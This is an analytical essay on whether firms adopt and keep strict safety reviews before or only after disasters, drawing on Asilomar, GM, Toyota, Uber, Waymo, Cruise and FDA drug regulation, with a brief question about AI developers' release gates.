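Rasmussen's work suggests that an excessively strict review can itself be dangerous. Very wide safety margins tend to deteriorate unpredictably under pressure, and it may be safer to work close to a boundary that everyone can see. Staff may start skipping a test they consider pointless, and then skip others that matter, whereas a firm that openly drops a redundant test at least knows what it has given up.

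The firm in the example could find better evidence in the gate's records. Suppose the gate would catch every fatal defect, and reviewers examined 200 products without finding one. The firm could then reasonably lower its estimate to 1 in 400. If the reviewers had instead found and blocked one fatal defect, the firm would have two failures in 400 cases, and its estimate should stay at 1 in 200. The public record is the same in both cases, with 200 products reviewed and no disasters. Even a record with no blocked products may understate the risk of removing the gate, because designers may have worked more carefully knowing that someone would check.

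## The view that strict reviews can be built before a disaster

People who think firms can set up strict reviews in advance see a disaster as only one source of information about danger, and an unusually harmful one. Firms can also learn from recalls, minor accidents, near misses and other companies' mistakes. Cooke (2003) argues in *Learning from Incidents* that an organisation that encourages staff to report more incidents can keep reducing their severity and the risk of a disaster.

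A simple calculation supports this view. Suppose something goes dangerously wrong in 1 of every 100 releases, and luck prevents a disaster 19 times out of 20. The firm would then have a disaster about once in 2,000 releases. Over 200 releases, it would have roughly a 10% chance of a disaster but an 87% chance of at least one dangerous event, and the first such event would be a near miss 95% of the time. A firm that took near misses as seriously as disasters would therefore usually set up a strict review before its first disaster. Researchers have looked for learning from near misses in car companies, coal mines, rocket launches and airlines.

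### Recalls, mines and rockets

Haunschild and Rhee (2004), in *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, studied every recall between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. They tested whether a company learned more from voluntary recalls or from those it was obliged to make, by estimating how each kind affected its later recalls. Voluntary recalls did more to reduce later involuntary ones, at least partly because companies learned less deeply when they acted under orders. The effect differed between specialist carmakers and those with a broad range of models.

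This suggests that a firm can improve without being forced to, but it is limited evidence that a firm can do so before a disaster. A company may recall a car voluntarily because people have already died in it. Recalling faulty cars early also leaves fewer faults that a company can be forced to fix, so its count of involuntary recalls would fall even if it had learned nothing. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls*, a later study of food recalls, calls the earlier findings on learning from recalls mixed.

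A study of American coal mines shows how much a mine learns from deaths elsewhere. Madsen (2009), in *These Lives Will Not Be Lost in Vain*, used federal data on fatal accidents from 1983 to 2006. The sample covered 20,864 mines and 938 fatal accidents, according to BYU, the university where Madsen worked, which summarised the results:

| Earlier event | Chance of a fatal accident afterwards | Duration of the effect |
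|---|---|---|
| Fatal accident at the same mine | About 85% lower | Two years, then fading to nothing by about the fifth |
| Minor accident at the same mine | 7% lower | One year |
| Fatal accident at another US mine | 2.5–3% lower | Stronger after three or four years, then tapering off |

A fatal accident therefore reduced later fatal accidents about 30 times as much at the mine where it happened as at other mines. Across the whole industry, though, the smaller effect prevented more accidents. American mines had about 39 fatal accidents a year, so a 2.5% reduction everywhere would prevent about one a year. Madsen estimated that any given mine has a fatal accident only once in 250 years, so an 85% reduction at a single mine would prevent about 0.003 a year.

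The 85% figure may rest on very few accidents. If the mines had only average risk, they would have had a total of seven or eight further fatal accidents in the two years after each of the 938 fatal accidents, and an 85% reduction would leave about one. Mines that have had one fatal accident are probably larger or more dangerous than average, so the real numbers may be higher.

These results support the case for prevention less than they seem to. Mines learned without a disaster of their own, but only after someone had died elsewhere. Minor accidents are a better test of whether firms can learn before a disaster, and they had little effect. Madsen's data also couldn't show how the mines improved. Madsen guessed that deaths remind other companies to follow their existing safety procedures, which is different from setting up a new review. The effect also faded, which fits the view that caution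 decays. Madsen attributes the fading partly to staff turnover of 37% a year, which would leave about a tenth of the original workforce after five years.

Rockets fail much more often than mines kill people, and many of their failures destroy only a satellite. *Making the Most of Failure*, in strategy+business, describes Madsen and Vinit Desai's analysis of more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they retained 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If they kept losing 11% a year, they would still have more than half of the knowledge from a failure after five years, whereas the coal mines had lost all of their improvement by then.

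The rocket result may be partly a statistical illusion. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists the rocket study among those that predict each outcome from the running totals of past successes and failures. In simulations, this method produced strong evidence of learning from purely random data. This happens because the total of past failures rises only after a failure. While that total stays the same, every event is a success until the last one, which is a failure. Failure therefore seems to become more likely as successes accumulate, and less likely again after each failure. The paper found little evidence that liver transplant teams learned from failure when it used a method designed to avoid this flaw.

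The paper didn't rerun the analysis of rocket launches, so that result could still be right. But the criticism is also a problem for the view that disasters bring reform, because if organisations often fail to learn from their own failures, waiting for a disaster is a poor plan too.

### Near misses

Airlines have unusually good information about near misses, partly because of aviation's incident reporting systems. In *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses*, Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley (2016) used data on US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found that an airline's safety improved after its own accidents, other airlines' accidents, and near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning of serious danger.

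Airlines pay attention to a fire on board or ice on the wings, but much less to a plane that rolls on the runway when it should be stationary, according to Claims Journal's *Airlines Aren’t Learning Enough From Near Misses* (2016). Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that airlines learn from a near miss only if it belongs to a category they recognise and they know that category has caused accidents before.

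The second condition considerably weakens the case for prevention. An airline can prevent a crash by reacting to ice on a wing, but it knows to react because other planes have crashed. A new technology has few past accidents to show which near misses matter.

Near misses can also be hard to interpret. Georgetown University cites a month of data from four airports on aircraft that came within three seconds of a possible collision on the ground. Atlanta had 21 such events and Memphis had 5, but Memphis had so much less traffic that its rate was more than three and a half times Atlanta's. And a high rate could mean either that an airport is dangerous or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together.

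Experiments suggest that near misses can make people less careful. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, but they rated the manager who failed differently. In other experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses felt safer and chose riskier options than people who didn't, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

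Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from this mistake. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) reports that both risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions against floods and hurricanes after a near miss. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) notes that NASA similarly did little to investigate when insulation broke off the shuttle Atlantis during a launch, because the mission succeeded. A few months later, another piece of insulation broke off the shuttle Columbia, and its crew of seven died.

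How people describe a near miss can change their reaction. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, ran experiments about hurricane evacuations, Caribbean cruises and deep-water drilling. People took more risk after a near miss if they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions if they saw it as a disaster that almost happened.

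A firm could use this finding by requiring staff to explain in every incident report what would have happened with ordinary luck. The experiments tested people's judgements, not companies' procedures. A written rule could require a review after certain near misses no matter how safe managers feel, but somebody would have to write that rule while nothing seemed wrong.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

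One of the best-documented safety reviews created before any disaster comes from university biology. It is unusual because the biologists first stopped their own experiments. Companies may offer other examples, including hazard studies at the British chemical company ICI and safety reviews at the driverless-car company Waymo.

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg was planning experiments with genes from SV40, a virus that can cause tumours in animals. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes how Robert Pollack, a colleague at another laboratory, worried that these genes might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not be sure that the laboratory's staff were safe, so he put the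 work on hold. Many researchers in the field were biochemists who thought of viruses as chemical ingredients and weren't used to microbiologists' precautions.

Other laboratories carried on. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and their colleagues had used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria can copy, to put a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*, where the gene worked. According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists elsewhere began asking for plasmids, and some planned the same kind of tumour-virus experiment that Berg had given up. Berg told the magazine that he "was really shocked."

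Berg then led a committee of the National Academy of Sciences. Its paper, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, July 1974), asked scientists throughout the world to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. The committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, to set up a group to study the hazards and write guidelines.

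The letter acknowledged that its concern was based on "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that scientists might have to abandon worthwhile experiments. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine reports that everyone observed the pause, which it calls the first of its kind in the history of science.

In February 1975, about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Lawyers and 16 journalists also attended. The scientists agreed, though not unanimously, that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorted experiments into four levels of risk and set safeguards for each. At the lowest level, scientists had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat, drink or smoke at work. At the highest, they needed air locks, showers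 and bacteria that could grow only in the laboratory.

The participants decided that some experiments should not go ahead with the facilities then available. These included copying DNA from highly dangerous germs and growing more than 10 litres of bacteria that could make harmful products. They also agreed that standards should be strictest at the start and change as methods improved and scientists learned more about the risks.

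NIH turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in July 1976. The guidelines set four levels of physical protection, P1 to P4, and three levels of biological protection, EK1 to EK3. For EK2, scientists had to use bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, they also had to feed those bacteria to animals to check that they were safe.

Legislators proposed laws on recombinant DNA in the 1970s, but none passed. NIH could still enforce its guidelines by withholding funding from researchers who ignored them. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, every institution with NIH funding for this work had to set up a local biosafety committee to oversee it. Each committee needs at least five members, including at least two from outside the institution who represent the local community.

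European scientists also agreed on controls without waiting for an accident. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* describes how one European scientific body compared the American and British guidelines in 1976 and left each country to choose between them, while another recommended the British version.

### Whether loosening the rules was erosion

NIH began to relax its guidelines within a few years. According to *Policy and Governance Perspectives for Regulation of Genome Edited Crops*, in the late 1970s and early 1980s NIH decentralised their administration, removed duplicate reviews and exempted some types of experiment. It also extended the guidelines to cover human gene therapy and the release of modified organisms into the environment.

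NIH had evidence of lower danger when it relaxed the biologists' rules, so the short time before that first weakening doesn't by itself show that their review failed to last. The biologists had planned from the beginning to revise the rules as they learned more, and the National Library of Medicine says that within a few years experience had shown the dangers to be minimal.

That experience is less convincing if it means only that no accident happened while scientists worked behind strict barriers. Direct tests of whether the bacteria could survive outside the laboratory or infect animals would be much better evidence, and the Asilomar participants had asked for such research.

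It is less clear that anyone with nothing to gain judged the evidence. Molecular biologists helped regulate their own field, and looser rules made their work easier. NIH had no product to sell, but it wanted the research it funded to succeed.

On balance, NIH seems to have relaxed its rules for good reason rather than let them erode. It loosened them for particular experiments while extending them to new ones, and the local committees still exist. An organization that had merely lost interest in safety would have had little reason to widen its review.

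### Why the biologists could stop

It helped that few laboratories could do this work. Seven scientists met with Berg at MIT in April 1974 to draft the request for a pause, and some of the field's leading researchers signed it. When the people who can do something dangerous mostly know each other, they can agree on a pause quickly and notice if someone breaks it.

Public funding was probably more important in the long run. Berg's restraint had not stopped other scientists from planning the same experiments, and an appeal to professional duty might have weakened as the work became more rewarding. Once NIH issued its guidelines, a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grant. Scientists were already used to taking guidance from NIH committees.

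Waiting also put little money at risk. The Asilomar statement notes that recombinant DNA had not yet had any practical application. A scientist who waited might lose credit for a discovery, but no company was giving up sales to a rival. The pause on most experiments was also short, lasting about seven months from the letter to the conference.

Laboratories that handled the most dangerous known germs already used some of these safeguards, including air locks, protective clothing and showers. The biologists' new step was to require such precautions for organisms that had not hurt anyone.

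The Asilomar case shows that strict reviews can come before a disaster. Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, point out that individual scientists organised the Asilomar meeting, whereas the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month later, was a treaty between states. But the case doesn't show that competing firms would do the same. Because the danger turned out to be small, it is also unclear whether the biologists would have followed the rules for decades if those rules had kept blocking valuable work.

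### Four disputed points

The three views make different predictions about four things:

1. Whether strict gates arise without a disaster. The biologists' guidelines did, but someone who thinks deaths must come first can reply that no firm was losing sales. A better test would be a company that set up a costly gate of its own before anyone had died.
2. How long gates last. If ordinary pressures wear down every review, the trigger should make little difference. If deaths are what give a review its force, gates that follow a disaster should last longer. Supporters of prevention expect a well-designed gate to last either way.
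3. Which features preserve them. People who expect decay look for continuing pressure from outside the firm. The biologists' experience suggests control over funding, outside members on review committees, and rules that say in advance when to relax a safeguard. It is also possible that such features work only while people remember a disaster.
4. Whether AI developers' gates constrain them when it is costly. Developers have published safety frameworks without waiting for an AI catastrophe, but publishing a policy costs little. Stronger evidence for prevention would be a developer that delayed or withheld a valuable model because of its own review, while its competitors kept going.

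## Car makers

After people died in their cars, General Motors (GM) and Toyota both reformed how they handled safety problems. Waymo, a driverless-car company, published its method for approving releases before it had a comparable disaster. Uber's self-driving unit and GM's robotaxi company Cruise changed their safety management after serious crashes, but neither lasted long enough to show whether the changes would have held.

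### How GM left a faulty switch on the road for 11 years

In several small GM cars of the 2000s, including the Chevrolet Cobalt and the Saturn Ion, the ignition key turned too easily. A driver's knee could knock it out of the "Run" position while the car was moving. The engine then cut out, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the front airbags might not inflate in a crash. GM began recalling the cars in February 2014. Insurance Journal (2018) reports 124 deaths linked to the defect.

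GM's board hired Anton Valukas, a former US attorney, to find out why the recall had taken so long. He told the Senate that a single engineer had approved a switch far below GM's own specification (*Testimony of Anton R. Valukas*, 2014). Prototype tests had revealed the problem before production began in 2002, according to *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York). GM therefore had a standard and tested the switch before launch, but one person could still approve it after it failed.

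Few people seem to have understood what the standard protected against, which may have made it easier to waive. Representative Kathy Castor said at a congressional hearing in June 2014 that three GM engineers, including the one who approved the switch, had no idea what the specification was based on (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016).

Customers and journalists soon reported that the cars stalled. GM's engineers knew about the stalling but did not realise that it also disabled the airbags, so they treated it as an inconvenience and debated whether a repair was worth the money. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) quotes Valukas's finding that the engineers rejected several fixes because there was "no acceptable business case". One rejected fix, a change to the key, would have cost less than a dollar per car.

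The recall eventually covered 2,190,934 vehicles in the United States, according to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2014). Changing the key on all of them at that price would have cost less than $2.2 million. GM later paid more than $2.6 billion over the defect, over a thousand times as much. Even a company that cared only about money would have changed the key if it had understood the danger. GM was therefore unlike the firm in the earlier example, which knew the risk and skipped a safety review because it cost too much.

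In 2006 the engineer who had approved the switch authorised a stronger one but kept the old part number. Investigators then spent years wondering why cars from before and after the 2008 model year had such different accident records when their switches seemed identical. The engineer told them the switch had never changed. They learned otherwise in 2013, when an expert working for a crash victim's family took two switches apart and compared them.

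In a May 2004 training presentation, a GM vice-president asked employees to become "gatekeepers of quality", who would stop problems or pass them to someone who could. But Friedman (2014), in *GM Consent Order Press Conference*, said NHTSA had found other training materials that discouraged employees from using words like "defect" and "dangerous". GM was also cutting engineering staff, and engineers who wanted a change that affected other models became responsible for the cost to those models too.

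### Why the recall committee did not know about the deaths

At GM, one committee recommended recalls and a second, made up of executives, decided whether to issue them. In December 2013 the first committee finally recommended a recall. The executives met on 17 December but did not approve it until 31 January. They waited because nobody had immediately told them about the fatal accidents, according to MPR News' *Engineer's 'switch from hell' began GM recall woes* (2014).

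GM had much of the missing information. Valukas found that the engineer leading the investigation had misread internal accident data and missed reports of deaths in the Saturn Ion (Insurance Journal, 2014). Representative Morgan Griffith said at the hearing that a state trooper's report on a fatal Cobalt crash had been in the legal department's files for about six years, and that only a legal assistant had opened it.

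Federal prosecutors found that some GM staff had also delayed the case by keeping the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until the company was ready to explain the problem and deal with it. The executives had the authority to order a recall, but people below them controlled when and how much they heard about the defect.

GM's definition of the defect also affected its count of deaths. Its original list of 13 included only deaths in which the front airbags had failed to inflate, so it left out a back-seat passenger who had died in the same crash as someone on the list.

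Valukas worked for GM's board, and the Center for Auto Safety calls his investigation damage control in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report*. The group says that he ignored 2,004 death and injury claims that GM had reported to NHTSA, and did not investigate why GM chose the weaker switch design in 2001. Those omissions mainly affect the question of who was to blame for the original design. Prosecutors and NHTSA separately confirmed that GM knew about the danger long before it acted. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Report Details NHTSA Failures in GM Ignition Switch Recall* (2014) describes how NHTSA also missed the defect.

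GM had faced an earlier safety scandal over fuel fires. Jennings and Trautman describe a 1973 memo in which a GM engineer noted that about 500 people a year died in such fires in GM vehicles, valued each death at $200,000, and put the cost to GM at $2.40 per car. Lawsuits over the fires were still producing large verdicts in the late 1990s. Even after these deaths, GM had no review in 2002 that could stop a substandard switch.

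### The 2014 reforms and the monitor

GM's chief executive announced the main reforms in June 2014. Barra (2014), in *GM CEO Mary Barra's Remarks to Employees on Valukas Report Findings*, said that GM had:

- appointed a vice-president of safety
- added 35 safety investigators
- started Speak Up for Safety, a programme that encouraged employees to report hazards
- moved safety decisions to the highest levels of the company
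- created a product integrity organisation to improve safety and quality.

Fifteen employees had also left the company. Barra wanted GM to keep the experience "permanently in our collective memories". That would be hard if people forget accidents as quickly as some safety researchers believe.

The reporting programme rewarded employees with recognition more than money. *GM's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record* (Godown, 2014) told Congress that employees who raised concerns might get a thank-you call, lunch with Barra or a plaque. GM also began giving NHTSA monthly details of its open safety investigations, so the regulator could ask about a problem before GM had decided what to do.

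Most of these changes made it easier to recall a dangerous car rather than to keep one from going on sale. The product integrity organisation was the main exception. Barra testified that it would check whole subsystems, because a chief engineer responsible for a car with 30,000 parts has to rely on other people to do their jobs. Such checks might have caught the connection between the switch and the airbags. But Barra did not tell Congress that the organisation could block a launch.

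GM had announced 44 recalls covering more than 20 million vehicles worldwide by mid-June 2014. The new process was finding defects that the old one had missed or tolerated. But Congress was scrutinizing it intensely, so those first months are weak evidence of how it would work once the attention faded.

Outside pressure continued for a few years. In May 2014 GM agreed to pay a $35 million fine, less than 1% of its 2013 profit, and to let NHTSA oversee its reforms for up to three years. In September 2015 it forfeited $900 million, nearly a quarter of its 2013 profit, to settle criminal charges that it had concealed the defect. As part of the settlement, it also accepted an independent monitor, an outsider who checks that a firm carries out promised reforms.

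*United States v. General Motors Company*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, lists four tasks for the monitor, Bart Schwartz. He was to assess how GM corrected earlier safety statements, whether it shared evidence from lawsuits with the people who decided on recalls, whether it followed its own recall process, and how it handled known defects in used cars. None of these tasks covered the decision to launch a new model. A judge dismissed the charges in September 2018, after prosecutors said GM had complied.

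### GM's record after the monitor left

GM's later recalls give mixed evidence. In 2021 it recalled every Chevrolet Bolt electric car it had built, about 142,000, because of battery fires that had killed nobody. It expected the recall to cost about $1.8 billion, though its battery supplier later agreed to pay most of that. But from 2016 GM repeatedly asked NHTSA to exempt millions of trucks and SUVs from the recall of Takata airbags, whose inflators could explode. GM had test results suggesting that the inflators in its vehicles were safe, but it also stood to save a lot of money. NHTSA refused the exemption in 2020.

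GM bought Cruise in 2016, and by 2023 Cruise was running driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise's staff played a video of the crash to regulators but did not tell them about the dragging, and a poor internet connection made the video hard to follow. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that the causes included poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It did not find that employees had set out to deceive regulators. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to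 federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other leaders and appointed a new head of safety. It never resumed driverless rides for the public. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The crash came five years after the monitor's work ended, and Cruise's handling of it repeated part of the ignition switch failure, because people who knew the most important fact did not make sure that the regulator knew it. But Cruise had its own managers, engineers and safety staff, so its failure is better evidence that GM never fully extended its reforms to a new business than that the reforms had decayed inside GM. The difference may not matter much to the public. A firm can keep a strict review for its old products while putting its newest and least understood product through a weaker one.

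### Toyota

Toyota's crisis began with cars that accelerated unintentionally. In 2007 the company negotiated a limited recall of floor mats, which could trap the accelerator pedal. An internal presentation in July 2009 listed the $100 million this saved among the company's "wins". In August 2009 a trapped pedal contributed to a crash near San Diego that killed four people. Toyota then recalled millions of cars.

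In 2010 Toyota appointed a senior quality officer for each region and said it would add about four weeks to the development of new models to look for faults. This extra time before launch is closer to a release gate than most of GM's reforms were. In 2014 Toyota also agreed to a $1.2 billion settlement, admitted misleading customers and accepted a monitor for three years. A judge later dismissed the criminal charge, as Automotive Fleet's *Toyota's Unintended Acceleration Criminal Charge Dismissed* reports.

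The next scandals concerned the tests that Japanese car makers must complete before the government certifies a model for sale. In 2022 Hino, Toyota's truck subsidiary, admitted falsifying emissions and fuel-economy data, and investigators traced the misconduct back to at least 2003. In December 2023 an outside committee found 174 new irregularities at Daihatsu, Toyota's small-car subsidiary, the oldest from 1989. In some crash tests, Daihatsu's staff set off the airbags with a timer instead of testing whether the car's own sensors would trigger them. The committee blamed extremely tight development schedules.

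Toyota admitted in June 2024 that it had broken certification rules in six tests in 2014, 2015 and 2020. The transport ministry found violations on more models that July and ordered the company to make changes. Toyota said the cars were safe, and some of its tests had been harsher than the rules required. In one, engineers hit the car with a heavier barrier than the standard specified. A manufacturer weakens the review when it decides for itself which rules matter, even though a harsher test may well be good evidence of safety.

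The misconduct at Hino and Daihatsu began before 2009, so it didn't arise because the reforms that followed the acceleration crisis had eroded. Those reforms did not reach it. Toyota's own violations are better evidence that the reforms eroded, or at least that they were narrow. The earliest came about four years after Toyota had promised more careful development, and some took place while the monitor was examining Toyota's statements and reports about safety in the United States. The monitor's task did not include Toyota's certification tests in Japan.

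### Uber and Waymo

On 18 March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The person in the driver's seat had been watching a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for times when its own system was in control. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one a few months before the crash. Its self-driving unit had no safety division and no formal safety plan.

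Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It restored the second crew member, turned the factory braking back on and began building a safety management system, a formal way to identify risks and assign responsibility for them. In December 2020 it agreed to sell the unit to Aurora, a competitor. The reforms followed a death, which fits the first view, but they lasted only about two years under Uber and were never tested under the pressure of a commercial launch.

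In 2020, the year it opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix, Waymo published an account of how it decides whether its cars are ready. Its reviewers go through the results of each safety method in order, consider the conditions in which the cars will drive, and approve the release if they find no unreasonable risk. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar et al., 2023) sets out the broader argument that Waymo uses to justify a deployment.

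Waymo (2025) describes twelve criteria for judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and says the industry has no agreed way to make that judgement. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, explain how the criteria feed into the readiness review. According to Future Transport-News' *Waymo details criteria for safe deployment of autonomous vehicles*, Waymo applies the process before it enters a new area, adopts a new vehicle or makes a major software upgrade.

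Waymo is a counterexample to the claim that a firm must have its own disaster before it adopts lasting safety reviews. It is weaker evidence that no disaster is needed, because Waymo published its method two years after a competitor's fatal crash in Tempe. Waymo was already interested in safety reviews before the crash and had released a general safety report five months earlier, in October 2017. But the crash made it much easier to justify a slow launch.

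Waymo also can't release everything its own reviewers approve, because it needs state permits. In its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), for instance, Waymo asked California's Public Utilities Commission to approve a new passenger safety plan for a larger operating area. If Waymo's internal review has stayed strict, the permit requirement may be part of the reason.

Waymo's record in 2026 raises doubts about how well its readiness review works. In 2025 it had recalled 3,067 cars because they drove past stopped school buses (Wilson, 2026, *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*). The recall was a software update, and most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix (Claims Journal, 2026, *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control*). NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix failed. Either Waymo approved the update in its readiness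 review even though it didn't solve the problem, or it doesn't put every change that affects safety through that review.

In November 2026 California barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered active construction zones. Waymo then went further than required and stopped freeway driving nationwide. It also issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). One was for driving in closed freeway lanes, which had caused no reported collisions or injuries. Waymo did not yet have a fix for it. The other was for mishandling directions from police officers at intersections. Federal investigators are separately examining a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

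These incidents don't prove that Waymo has loosened its review. Its fleet has grown, so incidents could rise even if each car drove as safely as before, and Waymo says its cars cause far fewer injuries than human drivers do. The freeway ban is more worrying, because Waymo didn't stop driving on freeways until a regulator acted. A strict internal review should have restricted driving there after the first few construction-zone incidents.

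The table shows the number of years from each reform (for Waymo, from publication) to the first documented weakening or failure. Where none is known, it shows the number of years until the business closed or changed hands.

| Firm | Trigger | Gate or reform | First documented weakening or failure | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GM | Its own disaster | Senior-level recall decisions and subsystem checks, 2014 | Cruise's incomplete account to regulators, 2023 | 9 |
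| Cruise | Its own crash | New safety leadership, 2023–24 | None known before GM ended the robotaxi business in 2024 | About 1 |
| Toyota | Its own disaster | Regional quality officers and longer development, 2010 | Improper certification tests in 2014, disclosed in 2024 | 4 |
| Uber | Its own disaster | Safety management system, 2018 | None known before the sale in 2020 | About 2 |
| Waymo | None of its own, perhaps Uber's | Readiness review, published in 2020 | School-bus fix that did not stop violations, 2025 | 5 |

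## Drug makers

US companies cannot sell a new medicine until the FDA approves it. Congress built up this system in 1902, 1938 and 1962, each time after a medicine killed or maimed children. The requirement is still in force, although the amount of evidence the FDA asks for has changed.

### A contaminated antitoxin and a poisonous elixir

In 1901 doctors treated diphtheria with antitoxin made from horses' blood. Thirteen children died after a horse in St. Louis caught tetanus and officials let some of its contaminated serum go out instead of destroying it all. Soon afterwards, nine children in New Jersey died from contaminated smallpox vaccine.

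The Biologics Control Act of 1902 applied to vaccines, serums and antitoxins. FDA's *Science and the Regulation of Biological Products* (2002) explains that the first rules under the act required producers to get a new licence every year, accept inspections and have a qualified scientist supervise production. The government could suspend or revoke a licence. Labels had to show an expiry date and the maker's licence number.

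Ordinary drugs had no such protection. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee wanted a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections, so its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison used as antifreeze. According to Ballentine's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981), the company tested the mixture only for flavour, appearance and fragrance before selling it. More than 100 people died, many of them children. A few simple animal tests or a check of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

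Selling an untested poison as medicine was legal. The FDA could seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. Inspectors recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons that Massengill had made.

A bill to replace the old drug law had already been stalled in Congress for five years, according to the FDA. Congress passed it in 1938, after the deaths, with stronger rules on drugs. A company now had to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug, and the agency had 60 days to refuse if it was not satisfied that the drug was safe. If the FDA did nothing, the company could start selling.

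### Frances Kelsey and thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that doctors in many countries also gave to pregnant women for morning sickness. In September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States. The FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a pharmacologist who had just joined the agency. It was the second application she had reviewed, and her supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review, according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

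Kelsey thought the application relied on anecdotes instead of clinical data. She rejected it four times as inadequate, and each time Merrell had to submit more evidence and the 60 days began again. UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe* reports that a Merrell executive pressed her with calls, letters and visits, and complained to her boss, who backed her. In February 1961 she read a British doctor's letter reporting nerve damage in patients on thalidomide, and then asked Merrell to prove that the drug did not harm a fetus.

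Merrell was on its fifth attempt to get thalidomide approved when researchers abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application. UChicago Medicine puts the number of babies born worldwide with missing or malformed limbs at about 8,000, while Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA* puts it at more than 10,000. The United States had about 17 cases.

A safety review created 22 years earlier, after a different disaster, kept thalidomide from winning US approval. Kelsey could hold the drug back by insisting on good evidence of safety, without having to foresee birth defects. "The law did work in this case," the FDA historian John Swann told The World (2013).

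It only narrowly worked, though. A busy reviewer, or one who trusted the drug's record in Europe, could have let the drug through by missing a deadline. Kelsey's delay also protected Americans partly because the harm appeared in other countries, where people were already taking the drug. A reviewer would not have that evidence for a product that goes on sale everywhere at once.

The 1938 law controlled sales but did little to control experiments. Merrell had given thalidomide to 1,267 doctors for what it called investigational use, and ten of the 17 American cases came from those samples.

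### What the 1962 law added

Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over prices, but had won little support for reform. In July 1962 his staff leaked Kelsey's story to *The Washington Post*. President Kennedy signed the Drug Amendments that October.

The amendments required a company to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling a drug, whereas previously it could go ahead if the agency did nothing. They also gave the FDA 180 days instead of 60 to evaluate a drug. Companies had to show, with "adequate and well-controlled" studies, that a drug was effective as well as safe. They also had to get consent from people in trials and promptly report harmful side effects. Neal Museum's *Drug Regulation in the United States Part II* (2024) notes that the government also reviewed drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 to check whether they worked.

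The trigger for the law is best described as a disaster abroad that made Americans realise how close they had come to one. Swann calls thalidomide the FDA's "most impactful near-miss", but a near miss probably wouldn't have led to the law if the public hadn't been able to see photographs of injured babies from Europe.

### How approval creates reviews inside companies

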